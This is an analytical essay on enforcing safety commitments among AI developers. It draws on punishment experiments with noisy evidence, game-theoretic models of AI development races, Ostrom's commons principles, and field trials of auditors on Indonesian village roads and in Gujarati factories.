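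Compulsory police didn't make the players richer either. Groups that failed to set up a police force earned 56 cents more per player than groups that had to pay for one, because they kept the dollar each player would have paid. Before subtracting that dollar, the police raised earnings by 44 cents per player. An industry looking only at its own profits might likewise decide that a safety overseer isn't worth the money. The public would disagree because it also benefits from the developers' safety work, so contributions are a better measure here than earnings.

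How well players know each other affects whether they want a monitor. Iacobelli and Singh (2022), in *Endogenous Institutions*, mapped social ties in 19 Nepali villages and had groups of three play a contribution game. Groups with close ties were 40 percentage points less likely to choose a monitor. In groups with few ties, cooperation was up to 22 percent higher with a monitor the group had chosen than with one the experimenters assigned. Close groups showed no such difference. Frontier developers have many personal ties but compete fiercely, so it isn't obvious which kind of group they resemble.

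### When the evidence is wrong

DeAngelo and Gee's players sometimes missed a cheater, but they never saw a false record. *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) added false records to the usual game. Groups of four played ten rounds, and each player received 20 units per round. Records of what others had given were accurate 100, 90 or 50 percent of the time. A wrong record showed a random number, and two players could see different numbers for the same person.

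With fines available, players gave an average of 16.8 units when records were fully accurate, 16.4 at 90 percent accuracy and 11.3 at 50 percent. Without fines they gave about 9, whether or not the records were accurate. Players with fines available earned 36.7 units a round at full accuracy, 35.5 at 90 percent and 31.2 at 50 percent, compared with about 35.4 without fines. Over ten rounds, an error rate of one in ten therefore eliminated the financial benefit of fines, even though contributions stayed high.

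Players in the experiment by Grechenig and colleagues punished more often when the evidence was poor, although the researchers had expected them to hold back. They punished on 12.8 percent of occasions when the records were perfect and on 25.2 percent when half the records were wrong, though the punishments were somewhat milder in the second case. For each point of punishment received, below-average contributors gave about 0.7 units more in the next round, while everyone else gave about 0.5 units less. With more errors, more of the punishment fell on people who responded by contributing less.

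The fifty-round experiment in the previous section suggested that ten rounds may be too few for punishment to pay off. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, therefore ran fifty rounds with groups of three, in which each player contributed all or none of their 20 tokens. In the noisy version, a player who contributed had a 10 percent chance of appearing on the public record as a free rider, but free riders never appeared as contributors. For each token the punisher spent, a regular fine took 3 tokens from the punished player and a strong fine took 6.

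| | Contribution, accurate records | Net earnings, accurate records | Contribution, noisy records | Net earnings, noisy records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fines | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Regular fines | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Strong fines | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

With noisy records, regular fines more than doubled contributions but left players poorer than no fines, although a simple comparison of the 20 or so groups in each condition could not rule out chance as the reason for that loss. Strong fines quadrupled contributions, and the gains roughly covered their cost. Strong fines are clearly better for getting developers to run their safety tests, but the cost would fall partly on honest developers, who would have good reason to campaign against them.

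However, harsh penalties may not make up for poor detection as fully as the condition *p* × *F* ≥ 6 implies. In *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, Baumann and Friehe found that would-be violators in a laboratory game about taking money from others responded strongly to the chance of punishment but not to its size. Sousa (2010) found that fines failed to promote cooperation in a public goods game when enforcement was unlikely. Companies may calculate more carefully than students, but an overseer with a fixed budget should probably spend it on inspection before asking for larger fines.

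### Whether a central punisher copes better

Errors also cause problems for a central punisher. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans* (Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni, 2016), ten players could move every four rounds between a group with peer punishment, a group with a single punisher and a group with no punishment. The single punisher was an eleventh player, picked at random, who paid nothing to fine the others and earned more when they contributed more, but saw the same unreliable records as everyone else.

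| Accuracy of records | Contribution (of 20): none / peer / central | Earnings: none / peer / central |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.8 / 18.4 / 14.4 | 26.1 / 31.6 / 29.2 |
| 90% | 4.7 / 16.6 / 14.8 | 25.5 / 28.8 / 27.9 |
| 50% | 4.0 / 9.8 / 9.0 | 25.4 / 25.9 / 25.7 |

Peer punishment did slightly better throughout, but with noisy records its lead over the central punisher was too small to be statistically reliable. Players also chose their own groups, so some of the differences between groups may reflect who joined them. With perfect records, the peer punishment group was the most popular. At 90 percent accuracy the three groups attracted similar numbers of players, and at 50 percent the group without punishment was the largest.

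The central punisher's popularity depended on its restraint. At 90 percent accuracy, a player who contributed everything received an average of 0.48 points of punishment a round from peers and 0.27 from the central punisher. When records were unreliable, central punishers that were less likely than peers to fine people whose records looked good attracted more players than either alternative by the end, while other central punishers kept losing members.

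Nicklisch and colleagues also work out how large a fine must be when records can be wrong. Take a group of five in which the other four contribute everything. A player who gives nothing keeps 20 units but loses 6.4 from the shared return, a gain of 13.6. Suppose the fine rises in proportion to what the record says the player held back, and let λ be the share of records that are accurate. For a group of this size, their formula puts the smallest deterrent fine on someone who appears to have given nothing at

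136 / (11λ − 1).

This is 13.6 units with perfect records, 15.3 at 90 percent accuracy and 30.2 at 50 percent. Honest players bear some of these fines. If all five contribute everything, wrongful fines and the cost of imposing them use up about 1.1 units per player each round at 90 percent accuracy and 11.1 at 50 percent. Full cooperation is worth only 12 units to each player, so at 50 percent accuracy, even fines that deterred all cheating would use up almost all of that benefit.

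Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, assigned groups to a punishment system instead of letting players choose. Each group had four contributors and an "authority" who shared in the public good but could not contribute. In half of the groups the authority did all the fining, and in the rest the contributors fined each other. When records were 100 or 50 percent accurate, contributions, fines and earnings did not differ significantly between the two systems. At 75 percent, groups with peer fining imposed more fines in the first fifteen rounds and contributed more in the last fifteen than groups with an authority, but earnings did not differ significantly. Errors reduced contributions in the long run under both systems. Each condition had only eight groups, which may be too few to detect modest differences.

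Some peers singled out the most generous contributors for punishment, but the authorities did not. Even so, Fischer and colleagues conclude that centralization has no benefit in itself, only through whatever else the central body brings. An AI overseer that saw only what rival developers already see would offer little beyond more restrained punishment. The case for an overseer rests on better access to evidence and on funding that cheaters can't block.

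Requiring several people to agree can also restrain punishment. In *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, Ambrus and Greiner (2019) let groups decide by majority vote whether to punish a member. Groups that voted cooperated more and earned more than groups whose members punished individually, whether records were accurate or noisy.

### How many accusations are false

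A test that is right most of the time can still produce mostly false accusations. Suppose an overseer runs 100 checks, 10 of which involve real breaches, using a test that catches 80 percent of breaches and wrongly flags 10 percent of compliant cases. The test flags 8 breaches and 9 of the 90 compliant cases, so only 8 of its 17 flags, or 47 percent, are correct.

Now the overseer runs a second, independent check of the same quality on those 17 cases. It confirms 6.4 of the 8 breaches and 0.9 of the 9 false alarms on average. The share of confirmed flags that are right is

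6.4 / (6.4 + 0.9) ≈ 88 percent.

The second check lowers the overall chance of catching a breach from 80 to 64 percent. In the five-developer example, where cheating gains 6 units, the penalty needed for deterrence rises only from 8.6 to 9.5 units if the overseer checks every developer. An honest developer's risk of wrongful punishment falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, and its expected loss from about 0.86 units to 0.10. The second check is therefore well worth making, provided the response to a suspected breach can safely wait for it.

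False alarms make up a larger share of flags as breaches become rarer. If only 1 of the 100 checks involves a real breach, about 7 percent of first flags are correct, and only 39 percent are after the second check. An overseer that deters nearly everyone will therefore spend much of its time investigating innocent companies, so it needs a way to clear them quickly.

All of this depends on the two checks failing for different reasons, and they often don't. Both may rely on the same documents from the developer or use the same flawed benchmark. A second reviewer who knows the first result may also look for reasons to agree with it. Suppose half of the 9 false alarms come from a missing log that makes a completed test look like a skipped one. A second reviewer using the same logs would repeat all 4.5 of those errors, plus about 0.45 errors from the other half. Only 56 percent of confirmed flags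 would then be correct, instead of 88 percent. The second check should therefore use different evidence, such as interviews with the engineers or a fresh run of the test, and preferably reviewers who haven't seen the first result. These calculations cover only honest mistakes, not deliberate misreporting by auditors.

### People who watch a shared resource

Farmers and foresters have dealt with the same detection problem for centuries. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) draws eight design principles from shared resources that had lasted for generations. One is that the monitors are users themselves or answer to the users. The others are clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, a say for users in changing those rules, penalties that start small and rise with repeated offences, cheap ways to settle disputes, government recognition of the users' right to organize, and, for large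 systems, several layers of organization.

Some of the communities Ostrom described hired guards who answered to the users, an arrangement closer to an industry-funded overseer than to pure peer monitoring. In others, monitoring took almost no extra effort because people did it during ordinary work, such as waiting at the ditch for a turn with the irrigation water.

Grechenig and colleagues argue that mild punishment on weak evidence is a poor compromise, and that an enforcer should either have good enough evidence to impose the proper penalty or impose none. Ostrom's small first penalties are consistent with this view if the evidence is good, as it often was in her cases. A small fine then warns someone who really did break the rule, and a mistaken fine does limited harm. An enforcer shouldn't use small fines to punish a company it merely suspects.

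Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld studied 49 forest user groups in Ethiopia for *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (2010). They used an experiment to identify conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others do. They used a survey to measure how much time members spent patrolling the forest, and counts of young trees to measure how well each group managed it. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had better forests, and conditional cooperators spent more time on patrol than free riders.

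These patrols took time and were voluntary, so the study is good evidence that some people will monitor each other when the stakes are real. It is weaker evidence about how much the patrols achieved, because the groups were not randomly assigned and cooperative villages may also have looked after their trees better in other ways. Patrol time also measures effort, not the probability of detection. Similarly, if an AI overseer reported only its hours of testing, readers would not know how likely it was to detect a violation.

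### Detecting a breach at an AI developer

A forest patrol can find a stump after the thief has left, but a breach by an AI developer can be harder to detect from outside. Electricity use and chip purchases may reveal that a developer is doing something large, but they don't show whether it stopped to run a promised test halfway through a training run. A company can also use a finished model internally for months before release, when nobody outside can query it and the evidence of a breach may exist only in company logs and employees' memories.

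Even with full access, people may disagree about what counts as a breach. In the laboratory, a contribution is a number, but the result of a test for dangerous capabilities depends on the instructions, software tools and time the evaluator gives the model. A developer whose model does badly can reply that the evaluator set up the test wrongly, and sometimes the developer will be right. Players in the noise experiments knew how often their records were wrong. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI safety evaluations, so an overseer can't calculate the proper fine from a formula like the one above. It could estimate its error rate by having inspectors examine cases where the right answer is already known.

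Rival developers are probably better placed than outsiders to notice some problems. They can test each other's released models, and their engineers know which shortcuts are tempting. They may recognize that a published safety result is implausible for the method described. They also hire from each other and share some suppliers, though confidentiality agreements limit what they can learn that way. An overseer with a legal right of entry is better placed than rivals to check unreleased models and training records.

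This division suggests letting rivals raise the alarm and an overseer investigate and punish. DeAngelo and Gee come close to recommending it. In their experiment, peer detection combined with fines on the worst offender caught produced contributions of 2.8 tokens when payment was compulsory and 2.7 when it was optional, so it worked whether or not players were keen to monitor. They also cite research on juvenile crime in which parents detected at least four offences, and friends more than five, for every one the police detected. However, individual players paid for the fines in their experiment, so it did not test a levy-funded punisher acting on tips from peers.

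A developer that reports a rival may be breaking the rules itself, just as free riders in the experiment paid to watch their neighbours. Its report may still be true, but competitors have a motive to exaggerate. Suppose rivals catch the same 8 breaches in 100 cases but wrongly accuse 30 percent of compliant developers instead of 10 percent. Only 8 of their 35 accusations, or 23 percent, are then right. If the overseer checks each accusation independently, with the same accuracy as before, about 70 percent of those it confirms are right. It would still need better evidence before imposing a serious penalty, and getting that evidence would require its own access to the accused developer's records.

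## Game models of safety enforcement in an AI race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that a developer could win by skipping safety work, which none of the experiments described so far included. Several later studies use this model to compare ways of enforcing safety.

Two developers race to complete *W* steps of work. In each round, a developer plays either safe or unsafe. Safe work costs *c* and advances the developer by one step, while unsafe work costs nothing and advances it by *s* steps, where *s* is more than 1. The two split a market benefit *b* every round in proportion to their speeds. Whoever finishes first takes a prize *B*, and if they tie, they split it. A developer that wins or ties through unsafe work faces a probability *d* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The table gives a developer's average earnings per round.

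| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays safe | *B*/(2*W*) + *b*/2 − *c* | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* |
| Developer plays unsafe | (1 − *d*) × (*sB*/*W* + *sb*/(*s* + 1)) | (1 − *d*) × (*sB*/(2*W*) + *b*/2) |

The bottom row multiplies the prize by *s* because an unsafe winner finishes sooner, which spreads the prize over fewer rounds. Han and colleagues usually set *b* at 4, *c* at 1, *W* at 100 and *B* at 10,000, and often set *s* at 1.5. Suppose the risk of a disaster, in which an unsafe developer loses everything, is 60 percent. Two safe developers then earn 51 units each per round. If one switches to unsafe work, it earns an average of 61, even after accounting for the disaster risk, and the other earns 0.6. If both are unsafe, each earns an average of 30.8. Unsafe work earns more whatever the rival does, so both choose it and earn 30.8 instead of 51.

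With a large prize, two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if *d* > 1 − 1/*s*, which is 0.33 here. Han and colleagues predict developers' choices using evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever earns more, as in the punishment-fund models. Safe play takes over only if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires *d* > 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 0.78. When *d* is between 0.33 and 0.78, developers would earn more if all were safe, but the population becomes unsafe.

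### Punishment as lost speed

In 2021, Han, Pereira and colleagues, in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, added a safe developer that gives up some of its own speed to slow a rival after an unsafe move. A real company might do this by reporting the rival's misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it. Copying the rival's last move doesn't help in this model, because a rival that starts unsafe gains half a step and the copier never catches up.

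Even very inefficient punishment helps. Suppose punishing reduces each side's speed by one step per round, so that the punisher stands still and the unsafe developer moves at half a step. The unsafe developer still wins, but in about 198 rounds instead of 67, so the prize is worth about 50 units a round to it instead of 150. By the paper's formula, safe developers that punish prevail over unsafe ones once the disaster risk exceeds about 0.6, compared with 0.78 for safe developers that don't punish. In a simulation with a disaster risk of 0.75, the population was unsafe 34 percent of the time with this kind of punishment, and 90 percent of the time when safe developers instead gave up the same amount of speed to reward each other.

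When the disaster risk is below 0.33, both developers earn more by working fast and skipping the precautions. Punishment still drives out some of the fast developers if punishers can slow a rival sharply with little loss to themselves, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards don't have this side effect, so Han and colleagues recommend rewards while the risk of a technology is unknown, and punishment once it is clearly high.

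However, the model counts only the developers' own losses from a disaster. At a risk of 25 percent, two unsafe developers each earn about 57.8 units a round, compared with 51 for two safe ones, a joint gain of 13.5. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by more than 54 units a round, the expected harm to them would exceed that gain. This threshold is only slightly more than one safe developer earns in a round, and the harm from frontier AI could be far larger. Much of the innovation that looks harmless in this model may therefore be worth slowing down.

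### Punishing only broken pledges

To avoid over-regulation, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, let developers choose whether to pledge to work safely. A pledge takes effect only if both developers make it. Developers that don't pledge can work unsafely without penalty, but those that pledge and then work unsafely lose speed. Either the other developer imposes this penalty and loses some speed itself, or an outside institution imposes it.

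A developer gains little by declining to pledge, because developers willing to pledge also work unsafely when the other developer declines. At a disaster risk of 60 percent, a developer that declines therefore earns 30.8 against a willing pledger, while two honest pledgers earn 51 each, minus any cost of making the pledge. A developer can do better only by pledging, cheating and escaping punishment, which earns it 61.

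The results were similar whether peers or an institution did the punishing. At low disaster risk, most developers openly declined to pledge and raced. In the dilemma range, pledges reduced unsafe work compared with punishment alone, especially when peer punishment was inefficient. Some false pledgers survived when punishing a rival slowed the punisher as much as the rival. The institution was less effective in the dilemma range when its penalty was half a step instead of a full step.

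This near-tie is weak evidence of which enforcer would work better, because the model leaves out most of the differences between them. Nobody pays for the institution in the model (Han and colleagues leave its budget to future work), and it never neglects its job. Both enforcers also learn of every breach one round later, without error.

The delay before a breach is discovered is critical. Suppose the penalty slows a violator by a full step, from 1.5 steps a round to 0.5, while its safe rival moves one step a round and finishes in round 100. The violator still finishes first if the breach stays hidden for more than 50 rounds. With a penalty of half a step, it finishes first even if the breach is discovered after one round, because it then matches its rival's speed and keeps its initial lead. The half-step penalty makes cheating unprofitable only when the disaster risk is above about 50 percent.

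Some versions of the race include uncertain detection. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), the market may find out that a developer is unsafe, and the developer then earns no benefit in that round. In the 2021 study of punishment, Han and colleagues report that adding a similar risk of detection didn't change their results, but this isn't evidence that poor detection is harmless. In the example above, the developer would lose only 2.4 units a round if exposed, while the prize is worth 150 a round before allowing for disaster, so even certain exposure would barely affect the decision.

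The two-player format also makes peer punishment look better than it would in a larger race. When punishing takes little speed from the punisher, it gives up 0.3 steps to slow the violator by a full step. The punisher then moves at 0.7 and the violator at 0.5, so the punisher wins the prize. If four more safe developers were racing at their full speed of 1, any of them would finish ahead of both. A company that cared only about winning would therefore leave the punishing to others. Han and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold with more players, but they did not model pledges among a group. An outside institution has an advantage when there are more than two developers, because it isn't racing and so can't fall behind by punishing.

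### Giving the watchdogs a reason to look

An outside institution may still choose not to inspect companies. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a system in which the government requires AI companies to use private regulators. A regulator can invest in good inspection, which costs it 1 unit and catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, or do nothing and catch none. Companies see the regulator's choice before they decide how to behave. Regulators slow the companies they catch to half the speed of a safe company.

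Bova and colleagues compare two ways a government could pay regulators. A "bounty" pays 1.2 units for catching unsafe companies. A "vigilant" incentive pays 1.2 units by default, but the government takes the payment back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. The table gives the regulator's earnings.

| How companies behave | Bounty: inspects / does nothing | Vigilant: inspects / does nothing |
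|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 1.2 |
| Safe only when the regulator inspects | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 / 0 | −0.57 / 0 |

Under the bounty, a regulator that deters every company catches nobody and can't cover its costs, so regulators stop inspecting and companies go back to unsafe work. Under vigilant pay, inspecting is worthwhile when companies respond to it, but not when they are always safe, so regulators can grow complacent after a quiet period. Inspecting is also not worthwhile when companies ignore it, because the regulator is too likely to miss an unsafe company and lose its fee.

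Vigilant pay only works if the government can discover what the regulator missed, so the government needs its own inspectors. Bova and colleagues leave open whether taxpayers, companies or users should pay, but they expect that companies buying oversight on an open market would pay more to regulators they thought would judge them favourably.

Bova and colleagues also compared this market with a government regulator that inspects companies directly and is equally good at detection. The government regulator deterred all unsafe work in the dilemma range, but it also slowed companies where fast work is beneficial in the model. They prefer the market for that reason, since private regulators stop inspecting where it is unprofitable.

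Their preference depends heavily on leaving out harm to the public. In one illustration, they put the disaster risk from language models at about 50 percent and assume that skipping precautions makes development four times faster. By the formula above, any risk below 75 percent would be worth taking, so they conclude that regulation would mostly be excessive. When they add large harms to outsiders, over-regulation is no longer an important concern. For catastrophic risks, their results therefore favour the direct regulator, provided it keeps inspecting.

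Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) asked in *Trust AI Regulation?* whether users could get regulators to enforce safety rules. In their model, a regulator receives funding only when people use AI products, much as it would from a levy on sales. In the basic version, the regulator always does better by not enforcing anything, because it is funded whether or not it enforces. Paying it extra to catch unsafe companies can produce a cycle in which enforcement makes companies safe, the regulator stops enforcing because there is nobody to catch, and unsafe products return.

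The cycle can end if users refuse products whose regulator has a bad reputation. Suppose funding is 4 units and enforcement costs 0.5. When companies act safely, a regulator that enforces the rules keeps 3.5, and one that doesn't gets nothing. If enforcement costs 5, a regulator loses money by enforcing the rules, so it stops enforcing them. Companies face the same deterrence condition as in the five-developer example. They save 0.5 by skipping safety work and risk a penalty of 1.5, so if all users trust the system, more than a third of regulators must enforce the rules to make compliance worthwhile.

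User trust is probably a weak check on frontier developers. Users would have to tell a careful regulator from a careless one, which is hard even for experts. They also have no influence over a model that a company uses only internally, and a catastrophe would harm people who never bought the product. Alalawi and colleagues say that their model doesn't fully capture the race between companies.

### The number of competitors and the speed of detection

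The University of Chicago model mentioned earlier, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), deals with that race directly. In the model, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching human-level AI has a negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always brings human-level AI sooner. It also makes a catastrophe less likely when human-level AI arrives if the number of firms is below the critical level, but more likely if it is above.

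This slightly complicates the case for a levy. In an industry with few firms, a large levy could reduce what developers spend on their own safety work, so the overseer would have to improve safety more than that spending would have. Mergers would reduce the pressure to race, but they would also leave fewer rivals to monitor each other and fewer companies to pay the levy. According to UChicago News, the model also implies that firms may ask for regulation out of self-interest, because common rules reduce the pressure to keep pace with rivals. The model doesn't compare enforcers or show who should make a firm's commitment credible.

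In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is high enough, both firms can keep to the pace of safety research without government involvement, because each knows that if it cheats, the other will start racing.

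However, firms can hide their progress until they deploy a model, and a cheater can use the delay in detection to build a lead that its rival's response can't erase. Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's profit at a rate of 40 percent a year and cuts its rival's at 20 percent, that safety research advances at half the full speed of development, and that firms discount future profit at 30 percent a year. If getting ahead of safety research carries a constant 15 percent annual risk of disaster, the paper's formula implies that the firms can avoid a race if they detect each other's progress within about three years. At 11 percent, they must detect it within about six months. Below 10 percent, they race however quickly they detect it. These inputs are invented, but the results show how much the permissible delay depends on the firms' beliefs about the danger.

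Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay with outside evaluators who work inside the companies, which would combine independent monitoring with punishment by peers. The punishment is the weakness, because racing endangers everyone, including the public. In the model, evidence arrives late but is always accurate, and in the basic version of the strategy a single departure sets off a permanent race. If firms behaved this way and had a 5 percent chance each year of a false alarm, their restraint would have only a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years. An overseer that could fine or suspend one company could correct a breach, or its own mistake, without starting a race.

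*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that faster detection isn't always better. In its model, each of two firms can stop development for good, but its rival learns of this only after a delay. If the delay is too long, racing until disaster becomes a stable outcome. But when the firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, a modest improvement in detection can also do harm. It reduces the disadvantage of waiting for proof that the rival has stopped, so a firm may no longer be willing to stop unconditionally. Much faster detection restores that willingness.

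### Six companies are not a population

The evolutionary models assume a large population. Han and colleagues use 100 developers in their simulations, and Bova and colleagues use 50 companies and 50 regulators. But there are about six leading American developers, and they may run the decisive race only once, in which case they would have no finished races to learn from. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that large companies may look further ahead than companies that imitate one another, but defend their method as a first approximation.

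The prediction changes in part of the dilemma range if developers look ahead instead of imitating each other. With the usual parameter values, a lone unsafe developer earns less than the 51 units it would get from safe work once the disaster risk passes about two thirds. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a population of imitators still becomes unsafe, but two firms that could verify each other's choices would have no reason to cheat, so they would need inspectors more than penalties. Below two thirds, a firm earns more by cheating on a safe rival, so they would need both inspectors and penalties.

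Real people don't fit either picture neatly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a version of the race with no punishment. Unsafe work raised a winner's risk of losing everything, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players chose unsafe work about as often when the maximum was 60 percent as when it was 90. The most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round, and players who were behind also took more risks. An evolutionary model reproduced the broad pattern, but it fit best when it assumed a lot of random behaviour and only a weak tendency to copy success. If companies react to each other this way, an overseer that visibly stops one breach early may prevent several more.

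Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the race with language models in place of people. In groups of three to five, unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of competitors, though the Chicago model might lead one to expect it to. The result is weak evidence about companies, because language models that could recite the rules couldn't always follow the state of the race.

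None of these models allows a developer to influence its enforcer. In practice, six rich companies can lobby for a smaller inspection budget or a milder penalty, and they can bargain with one another over what counts as a breach. Small concessions could matter a great deal, since in the pledge model, cutting the penalty from a full step to half a step is enough to let a cheater win the race.

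## Field trials of outside auditors: Indonesian roads and Gujarati factories

Auditors can take bribes or write whatever report will get them hired again. Two large randomised trials tested whether outside auditing works under those conditions, one on village roads in Indonesia and one on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Measuring theft from a road

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages in Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village had a grant of about $8,800. An elected committee bought the materials, hired the workers and accounted for the money at three public meetings. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 percent of these projects. Olken chose nearly half the villages at random and told them, before construction began, that the agency would definitely audit them and read out its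 findings at a village meeting.

Olken also randomised two attempts to get ordinary villagers to monitor the project. The public meetings usually drew 30 to 50 people, mostly from the village elite, because Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation. In a third of the villages, Olken's staff had 300 or 500 invitations handed out before each meeting. In another third, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form, and staff summarised the replies at the meeting.

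To find out how much money had gone missing, engineers dug ten holes at random points in each finished road and measured the layers of sand, rock and gravel. They used these measurements and the road's length and width to estimate the quantity of materials, then used local prices and interviews with workers to estimate the road's actual cost. Some material is lost even when builders are honest, such as sand that falls off trucks, so Olken had four short test roads built to measure normal losses. The difference between the village's accounts and the engineers' estimate averaged about 24 percent of spending.

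The table gives the fall in missing spending on the roads, in percentage points. The ranges come from three ways of doing the statistics.

| | All major items | Materials | Unskilled labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain government audit | 4.8 to 8.5 | 3.4 to 7.8 | 4.1 to 9.0 |
| Invitations | 2.1 to 3.0 | None (a rise of 0.5 to 1.4) | 14.3 to 21.5 |
| Invitations and comment forms | 1.5 to 2.4 | 1.0 to 2.8 | 9.0 to 13.2 |

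Olken estimates that the audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. In the simplest comparison, it fell from 27.7 percent to 19.2 percent. An audit cost $335 and reduced theft by about $468 per village, and better roads added to the benefit.

The threat of an audit, rather than the audit itself, seems to have reduced theft. Theft was no lower in villages audited both during and after construction than in villages audited only afterwards, and the later audit took place after the engineers had finished measuring. This is encouraging for an AI overseer, which must deter the worst breaches before they happen.

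However, almost a fifth of the money still disappeared in villages that knew an audit was coming. Auditors found something wrong in 90 percent of villages, but mostly missing receipts and skipped procedures, which rarely amount to proof of theft. The probability of detection, *p* in the deterrence formula, therefore stayed well below one even though inspection was certain. The penalty was also weak, since prosecutions were rare and officials mainly risked embarrassment or losing an election. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, Olken's estimates suggest that audits reduced missing spending to about 6 percent.

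Officials may also have shifted some of their cheating to hiring, which the auditors didn't check. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than elsewhere. Across all households, the average was 30 percent. Olken can't rule out that officials hired relatives because they worked harder, but he thinks nepotism is more likely. Similarly, an AI developer whose pre-release tests are closely inspected might cut back on safety work for models that it uses only internally.

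### Why more villagers made little difference

The invitations increased attendance by about 15 people, or 40 percent, and made it more likely that someone would bring up a corruption problem. But neither form of participation reduced total missing spending by enough to rule out chance. The invitations did reduce the theft of wages, but labour was only about a fifth of a road's cost, and materials were more than two thirds.

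Olken's explanation is free riding. Committees often stole wages by persuading people to work as volunteers and then billing the project for their pay. A labourer who discovered this could demand the money, but a road with too little gravel harms everyone in the village slightly, so no one has much reason to confront the committee. Ignorance is a less likely explanation, because villagers' suspicions in a survey matched overcharging for materials better than they matched missing wages.

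The effect of the comment forms also depended on who handed them out. Missing spending fell by roughly 5 to 9 points when schools sent the forms home with children, though some of these estimates are statistically weak. It did not fall when neighbourhood heads handed them out. The heads apparently gave the forms to their supporters, since the comments in these villages were more favourable even though more money was missing.

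Participation may also have worked better than Olken's averages suggest. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, found that participation greatly reduced missing spending in villages without a government audit but had no effect in villages with one. They argue that people stop monitoring when they can rely on a credible auditor. Olken had assigned both treatments at random, so the comparison is fair, though each group is smaller than the full sample.

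If they are right, an AI overseer could weaken whatever monitoring developers already do, and the two together would catch less than the sum of what each would catch alone. The effect might be smaller among developers than among villagers, because a developer can win customers by exposing a rival, while a villager who exposes the committee mostly makes enemies.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the factories

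Olken's auditors worked for the government, but in Gujarat the most polluting factories had to submit a yearly audit from a private firm they hired. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

The existing system had safeguards on paper. An audit team could take on at most 15 factories a year, a firm could audit the same factory for only three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors that filed false reports. But factories could shop for a lenient auditor. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. For the lower price, auditors often can't have taken all the readings they reported.

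The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For a random half of them, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
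- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at factories under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect a check. The table compares the two groups. The first three rows cover all pollutants, and the last two cover only airborne particles.

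| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. They favoured numbers between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, perhaps because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a wide one. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

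Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories in the reformed group. For a common measure of organic water pollution, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

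The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all of the reductions. These factories faced the greatest risk of punishment if auditors reported honestly. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities over 70 percent of the time, but it did so less than 10 percent of the time for readings up to one and a half times the limit. Honest auditing made factories respond to the penalties the regulator actually imposed, which were much more lenient than the written standard.

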